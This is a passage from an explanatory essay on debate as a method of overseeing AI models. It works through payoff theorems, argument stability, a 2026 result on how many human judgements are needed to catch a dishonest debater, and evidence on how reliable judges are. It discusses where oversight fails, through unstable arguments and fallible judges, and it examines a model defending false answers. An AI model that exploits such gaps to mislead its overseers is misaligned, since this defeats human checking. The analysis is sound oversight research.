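Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with the 100-step argument, split into all its steps at once. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If she can't locate the error either, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other:

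$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

On average she gains nothing, and Bob never had to find the error.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels of splitting and $\rho$ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. First, if Alice answers every question correctly and her way of splitting them is stable enough, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that needs only moderately more computation and keeps her average payoff to at most

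$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is as small as one likes, though a smaller value requires more computation from Bob. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

The second part shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof's method of building the strategy requires the correct answers, so nobody can use it in practice. Each extra subquestion in a split also multiplies Bob's computation by eight, so a debate would have to divide the 100 steps over several rounds. The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one.

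### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same probabilities against a correct argument. If all 100 steps are right but Bob claims that one is wrong, Alice can win only 0.01 by choosing a step and showing that it is right. That may be less than the initial reward she lost when Bob rejected her answer.

The first part of the theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

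$$P(\text{combined answer is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, an error probability of 1% per step can make the conclusion certainly wrong, so $\rho$ is 100. An argument based on a majority is much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If Bob wrongly denies it, he must therefore understate at least one study's probability of being right by about 26 percentage points, which gives Alice a large gain, and $\rho$ is only about 4.

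If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. The protocol is then safe but useless for that question. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and a later version corrects the definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits the claim and answers each part. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges the last claim. If most of the 99 studies are really against Alice and she says that 66 support her, Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a study she has misreported. If she says that only 50 do, his chance may be as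 low as 2%.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses a single debate with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. This bound holds for every question, not just on average. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ levels of 99 parts each, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom level. Around 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95% chance of catching her.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it relies only on human judgements and not on knowledge of how people reach them. The number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$. If every step of an argument must hold, the judge therefore can't do much better than checking most of the steps.

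This is a serious restriction for what-if questions. A claim that no change to 20 yes-or-no inputs flips a model's output is false if even one of the 1,048,575 alternatives flips it, so the obvious argument for the claim is as unstable as possible. Now suppose the question is whether most alternatives leave the output unchanged, and Alice lists 99% of them as unchanged. If most alternatives actually flip the output, checking one of her listed cases at random will expose her about half the time. But sampling could already answer that question without a debate. Debate would add more if trained networks allow other arguments that are stable and can rule out every exception, but neither paper shows that they do.

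### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems assume that the human judge answers the last question correctly. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. So the supervisor can't treat a single loss as proof that she is wrong, and has to run more debates to see whether she loses more often than the judge's errors would explain.

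An error rate of 1% would be good for human reviewers. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe false claims. Barnes and Christiano got poor judgements from online workers until they screened the workers for attention and critical reasoning. In their physics debates, the two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a step was about 100% or 96% likely to be true, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to decide for the honest side. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the judges were right.

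Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 used AI models in similar debates. Li and colleagues take the results as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges check other models' output more accurately. But the experiments used standard question sets, so they don't show whether debate helps anyone predict what a model would do after a change.

Debates about some what-if questions can end with a measurement instead of a human judgement. If the last point in dispute is what one component outputs after a stated change, the supervisor can make the change and measure the output. This test is also easy to repeat, so an argument that would need a million human judgements may be practical to check with a million runs of a small model. People would still have to decide whether the split is valid and whether each run tests the claim in dispute, which are the kinds of judgement that Ought's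 participants found difficult.
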